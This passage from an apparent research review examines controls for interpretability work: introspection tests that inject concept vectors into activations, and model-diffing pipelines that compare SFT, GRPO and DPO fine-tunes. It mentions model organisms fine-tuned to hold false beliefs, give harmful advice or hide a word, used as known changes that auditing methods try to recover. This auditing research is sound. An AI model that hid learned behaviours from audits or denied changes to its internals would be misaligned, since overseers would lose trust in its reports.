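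Ferrara's model had the opposite training and learned to report random vectors. All of his training examples also removed the original activations at the same three tokens, so the model may have learned to detect their absence. The test doesn't show that it would detect a scaled activation, a suppressed attention head or a sparse-autoencoder feature, all of which appear elsewhere in his experiments. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models may have several separate circuits, each supporting one narrow introspective ability, which is a reason to doubt such transfer.

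If the trained model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because training doesn't always work. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's study, the best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% after the same training. A known-positive model's failure therefore counts against the pipeline only if separate evidence, such as the model's score on the training examples, shows that it learned the task.

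### A missing path or a reluctant one

The failure between state and report could occur because ordinary models have no path from one to the other, or because they have a path that the default question doesn't activate. Several studies of concept vectors support the second explanation.

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied alterations by default, although its residual stream contained a clear signal. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.
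- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that training one constant vector, added in every run, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives on new concepts. Its interpretation is that the vector mostly makes the model more assertive in its reports and leaves the underlying mechanism as it was.
- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something has changed even when they can't reliably identify the concept.

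Llama-3.1-8B allows the most direct comparison, because Ferrara tested it and so did Zou and colleagues. In the main OWMI comparison, its AUROC was 0.482 on 56 pairs. When Zou and colleagues asked it to name the altered position or answer "none", it named the correct position in 44.3% of altered runs on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions.

These results don't contradict each other. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. Llama also made many false reports. With one set of labels, it answered "none" in only 13.3% of unaltered runs. But the comparison shows that a model can fail one question about its internals and do much better than chance on another, so a null result on OWMI's question can't establish that no path exists.

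Zou and colleagues also found a plausible place where such a path could be blocked. Some attention heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. Restoring the middle-layer heads' unaltered outputs suppressed the reports even when the later heads still supplied the position, so a model of this kind could contain the information and still answer "none".

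The depth of the alteration might matter too. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which used a similar test of location, the correct answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20 after an early alteration. Ferrara's main alteration was at layer 16, which may leave an untrained model too few layers to form a report. Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because his breadth experiment also found nothing at layer 8 and the trained model could report changes at layer 16.

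### The signal in Qwen's confidence

Qwen2.5-7B output "no change" in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs with readable answers. But its average stated confidence was lower in the altered runs (0.62) than in the sham runs (0.86). Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara first took this as evidence that the model could judge the accuracy of its own reports, then corrected the interpretation. The model always answered "no", so it was right in every sham run and wrong in every altered run. Predicting whether the report was right was therefore the same task as detecting the alteration. Ferrara then concluded that the model's confidence carries some information about the alteration but its answer carries none.

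In this case, the main score missed a weak report, and nothing in the trained model's perfect result indicated that it would. The null result also applies only to the yes-or-no answer, because some information reaches Qwen's output outside the field that Ferrara used to score detection.

The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. Qwen's estimate was the largest of eight, and Ferrara did not correct for examining all eight. The 96 sham runs used only 24 different questions, each repeated four times. With nothing altered and no random sampling, the repeats should give nearly identical answers, but the interval assumes they are independent. In the worst case, with only 24 independent runs per condition, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean the model detected anything, because a disturbance can directly lower the number it states.

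### Random perturbations of unequal strength

The random perturbations were supposed to affect the model's next-token predictions as much as the alteration did. Ferrara measured the effect with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Model | Effect of the alteration | Effect of the random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.231 |
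| Mistral-7B | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Other six | Not matched | Not matched |

Only Qwen's perturbation was properly matched. Mistral's was 41.2% too strong, and the other six models got a random vector of a standard length, not adjusted for its effect. Ferrara has since computed matched strengths for all eight models, but none of the reported experiments uses them.

The poor matching does little to weaken the null result, which depends on the comparison with sham runs. It would matter if a model had outperformed the sham runs, because it would then be hard to tell whether the model had detected the particular alteration or only a disturbance of that size.

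The random runs complicate the conclusion, because they show that at least one kind of internal change does affect GLM-4-9B's verdict. The model reported a change in 4.5% of sham runs, 6.7% of altered runs and 38.0% of runs with a random vector. Comparing the random runs with the sham runs gives an AUROC of about 0.67, without any training. Ferrara reasonably interprets the pattern as a response to disturbance in general. Even so, it rules out one explanation for GLM's failure on the main alteration, which is that the model's verdict never responds to its internals.

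The main alteration may have disturbed GLM less than the random vector did. There was no linear probe for GLM, so nobody knows how strong a trace the alteration left. Testing GLM with random vectors of different strengths would show how large a disturbance must be to change its reports. It would also provide a positive control that doesn't depend on training the model to pass it.

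## Fine-tuning as a known difference between two models

Researchers often compare a model's internals before and after further training, which they call model diffing. Fine-tuning can provide a positive control for this comparison, because the researcher knows that the training changed the weights and what it was for. However, the two models need to differ by more than two runs of the same training recipe do. Such runs produce different weights if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples, so a pipeline that detects any difference at all would also detect one between reruns.

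In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to several kinds of training. Their pipeline detected one kind clearly and did not detect another.

### Using reruns as the reference

The main experiments start from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and train it to turn requests into correctly formatted function calls. They cover three training methods:

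- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with correct answers and makes those answers more likely. The main runs took 29 steps on 900 examples and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights equal to 0.37% of the model.
- GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. These runs changed all the weights over 100 to 300 steps.
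- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer and makes the better one relatively more likely. These runs also trained a LoRA adapter, for 12, 29 or 60 steps.

Chen and colleagues ran every model on the same 500 passages of general text and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layers 14 and 22. A sparse autoencoder for each layer, trained only on the original model, turned each recording into 50 active features out of 32,768. For every pair of features, one from each layer, the researchers multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over the passages. They kept the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. The distance between two models with lists *A* and *B* is

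$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 300 of the 10,000 pairs differ, *D* is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058.

Four SFT runs with different seeds give six pairwise distances, which form the noise band. A trained model counts as outside the band if it is further from the original than any two of these runs are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Outside the band |
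|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034 to 0.038 | 0.057 to 0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030 to 0.033 | 0.032 to 0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035 to 0.039 | 0.034 to 0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The fifth SFT model, an earlier run that did not contribute to the band, lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. SFT also passed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of autoencoders, where all four models fell outside their band.

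The band has to come from the same training recipe as the models being tested. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT but trained all the weights, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart. Against that band, the LoRA models' distance of about 0.06 would have looked like noise. The models with all weights trained were 0.308 to 0.319 from the original, so they were still easy to detect against their own band.

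A figure of 17.8 standard deviations suggests an astronomically small *p*-value, but four reruns can't support one. Suppose SFT changes a model no more than a change of seed does, so that the original behaves like a fifth run. Any of the five could then be the odd one out, and the original would be that one up to a fifth of the time. With *k* reruns, the best guarantee is therefore

$$p \leq \frac{1}{k+1}$$

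however large the distance. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, all of which fell outside their band, for a *p*-value of at most 1/21, or 0.048. Even this bound treats the original as just another run, although every run started from it.

### A change of GPU as large as a change of seed

After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues found that the type of graphics chip affected their results. When they computed the original model's list of pairs on two types of chip, using the same weights and texts, the two lists differed by 0.037, about the distance between two training runs. They attribute the difference to rounding, which can reorder pairs close to the 10,000-pair cutoff.

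The error had made the effect of DPO appear, convincingly, to grow with the number of training steps. Of 4 models, 0 fell outside the band after 12 steps, 2 after 29 and 4 after 60. Once every list came from the same type of chip, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the effect depended on the number of steps. The SFT result still held after the correction.

The chip result also suggests that even a very small change puts this distance well above zero. A rounding difference, 12 steps of DPO and 60 steps of DPO all move the list by about 0.03 to 0.04. Perhaps almost any change reorders the pairs near the cutoff, and only a much larger one, such as SFT, moves the list further.

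One of the study's checks may have been too easy to pass. Before interpreting the DPO results, Chen and colleagues required DPO to move the list by more than the width of the SFT band, about 0.005, and it moved the list by more than 0.03. But in the original analysis, the DPO models and the original model had run on different chips, which could have been enough to pass the check without any training. On a single type of chip, where repeated runs match exactly, a pass does show that the weights changed, though perhaps not by much.

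### Why the pipeline may have missed GRPO

GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 21 to 50 percentage points. The SFT model scored 64%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the pipeline detected the SFT training and missed the GRPO training.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on function-calling prompts but distance on general text, so their results don't show that GRPO improved the model without changing its internals. They also repeated the distance comparison on function-calling prompts, where the distances between GRPO runs varied about 25 times as much as on general text. The smallest shift the pipeline could flag on those prompts was 0.081, about three times the shift that SFT had produced on general text, and the SFT control failed. The null result for GRPO on function-calling prompts is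 therefore not evidence that its internals were unchanged.

On general text, the shift after SFT was about ten times the smallest shift detectable with the GRPO band. Passing this control shows that the pipeline can detect a change that large in how the model processes ordinary text. GRPO may have made a smaller change, or one that appears mainly on function-calling prompts. Direct measurement of the residual stream did show a change after GRPO, about 60% as large as the one after SFT.

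The test can also miss a change that every GRPO run makes. Suppose two runs each replace 180 of the original's pairs, a distance of about 0.035, and 90 of those replacements are the same in both. The runs then also differ from each other by 180 pairs. Because each run is as far from the original as from the other run, the test detects no change, even though the runs share half of their replacements.

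The GRPO distances fit this example closely, so about half of the replacements in one run must also occur in another. GRPO training may not have caused these shared replacements, because the same pairs may be near the cutoff in every run, where a small disturbance could replace them. Comparing them with the pairs that switching chips replaces would help separate the two explanations. The GRPO band is also a poor estimate of seed noise, since it mixes runs of different lengths and includes one with a modified reward.

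SFT may be an unusually easy control. According to Chen and colleagues, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic biases a model's activations even on the first tokens of random text, strongly enough to identify the topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their SFT signature may be such a bias, because all 900 examples were function calls.

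Two harder controls would be straightforward: SFT on the same examples mixed with ordinary text, and scaling down the weight changes in the existing SFT adapters until the pipeline no longer detects them. The scaling control would give a detection limit for a change from real training, although reinforcement learning might still change the model in a different way.

### Random features detect the same difference

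To test whether the pipeline needed its trained features, Chen and colleagues replaced them with 32,768 random directions and kept about 50 active at a time, as before. They compared the distance between SFT and GRPO with the distances between GRPO runs.

| | Trained features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between GRPO runs | 0.037 | 0.120 |
| Distance from original to SFT | 0.063 | 0.160 |
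| SFT's excess over the average, in standard deviations | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| Distance from original to GRPO | 0.038 | 0.120 |

Every distance grew, but the conclusions stayed the same. The random directions detected SFT as clearly as the trained features did, and both missed GRPO. The detection of SFT is still valid, but it didn't depend on the autoencoders' training. Two further measures that use only the residual stream, with no features, also put all 20 SFT runs outside their band.

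The control used only one random set, so another set might do worse. Its figures also predate the chip correction, and Chen and colleagues did not check how much the choice of chip affects the random directions.

Trained features are still useful here for describing the change. Among the pairs that SFT dropped but every GRPO run kept, Chen and colleagues found that pairs involving a single layer-22 feature, which responds to digits, white space and markup, made up 63% of the dropped weight. They suggest that SFT taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate. The random directions can't be used to test this description because they have no meanings to compare.

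A causal test gave the description little support. Removing the layer-14 features paired with this one raised its activation by 4.9% in the original model and 5.7% in the SFT model. If SFT had weakened the connection, the effect should have been smaller after training.

### Reading a model's text through a second model

Chen and colleagues also compared SFT and GRPO using only the text the models wrote. Each model wrote four continuations of each of 24 prompts. A separate small model, Pythia-70m, then processed the prompts and continuations, and its own sparse autoencoder extracted 32 features. To see whether GRPO concentrates features on fewer texts, the researchers calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across the texts, which measures how evenly the activity was spread.

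Using the same reader for both models gives their texts a common set of features, but the comparison doesn't use the audited models' activations. If two models write the same text, the reader returns the same result even if their internals are very different. A detected difference would be evidence about the text, and a null result could occur despite a large internal change that doesn't affect the wording.

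The result was null, with an average change in entropy of −0.005 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to count only changes of at least 0.5 as meaningful. They checked the measure by changing the sampling temperature. This is a suitable control here because temperature affects the text as it is generated, and the reader measures that text.

| Comparison | Change in entropy, in standard deviations |
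|---|---|
| SFT and GRPO, main run | −0.005 |
| Temperature 0.5 and 1.5 | +0.18 |
| Temperature 0.3 and 2.0 | +0.21 |
| Required for a detection | 0.5 in either direction |

The entropy moved in the expected direction, but even the extreme change from 0.3 to 2.0 produced less than half the required effect. Unlike with luxia's KV features, the placement of the control can't explain the weak response. The 32 features may be a poor choice, or the identical prompts in both sets of texts may dilute the difference.

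The measure is also noisy. Repeating the comparison for one GRPO model with different numbers of prompts and continuations gave values from −0.19 to +0.32, a range that includes both temperature effects. Chen and colleagues conclude only that entropy did not collapse, and they treat the result as supporting evidence. Even that gives the result too much weight, because a test that can't detect such a large change in temperature could also miss a considerable effect of training.

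### Crosscoders and known changes

A broader control uses several models, each with a different known change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten fine-tuned models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one vector per model, and the vectors' relative length indicates how strongly each model uses the feature. A relative length of 0.5 means both models use it equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means it belongs almost entirely to one model.

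Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook small changes because they learn mostly what the two models share. Kassem and colleagues reserved features for the differences and added a term to the training objective:

$$L_\Delta = \lVert (b - a) - \hat{\Delta} \rVert^2$$

Here *a* and *b* are activations from the original and fine-tuned models, and Δ with a hat is the difference that the reserved features predict. The term penalises the crosscoder for failing to reproduce the difference between their activations.

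The known changes included false beliefs, harmful advice, hiding the word "gold" and a preference for cats learned from sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted the change as recovered if adding or subtracting a feature's vector affected behaviour in a relevant way and the texts that activated the feature fitted the training. The new method recovered all ten changes, while older crosscoders recovered four to six.

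Some recoveries were much more convincing than others. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Adding the recovered vector to the original model made it endorse the claim. Adding the vector recovered for a preference for cats made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The researchers knew what they were looking for in each case, which makes a partial match easier to accept.

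As a negative control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a false difference. This control is very easy to pass, though, because identical copies compute the same activations from the same text. Two reruns of the same fine-tuning would be a harder test, because they differ internally and a method built to find small differences might report seed noise as a learned behaviour.

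The crosscoder's own training adds another source of seed noise. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a related design three times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. A researcher with a single run could have missed the second feature even though neither model had changed.

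Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested their design on simulated activations with 102 concepts that only one of the two models had. It recovered more of these concepts than older crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives. In preliminary experiments, it worked poorly for comparing original models with their fine-tuned versions. Success on simulated differences is therefore weak evidence that the design would detect what fine-tuning changes.
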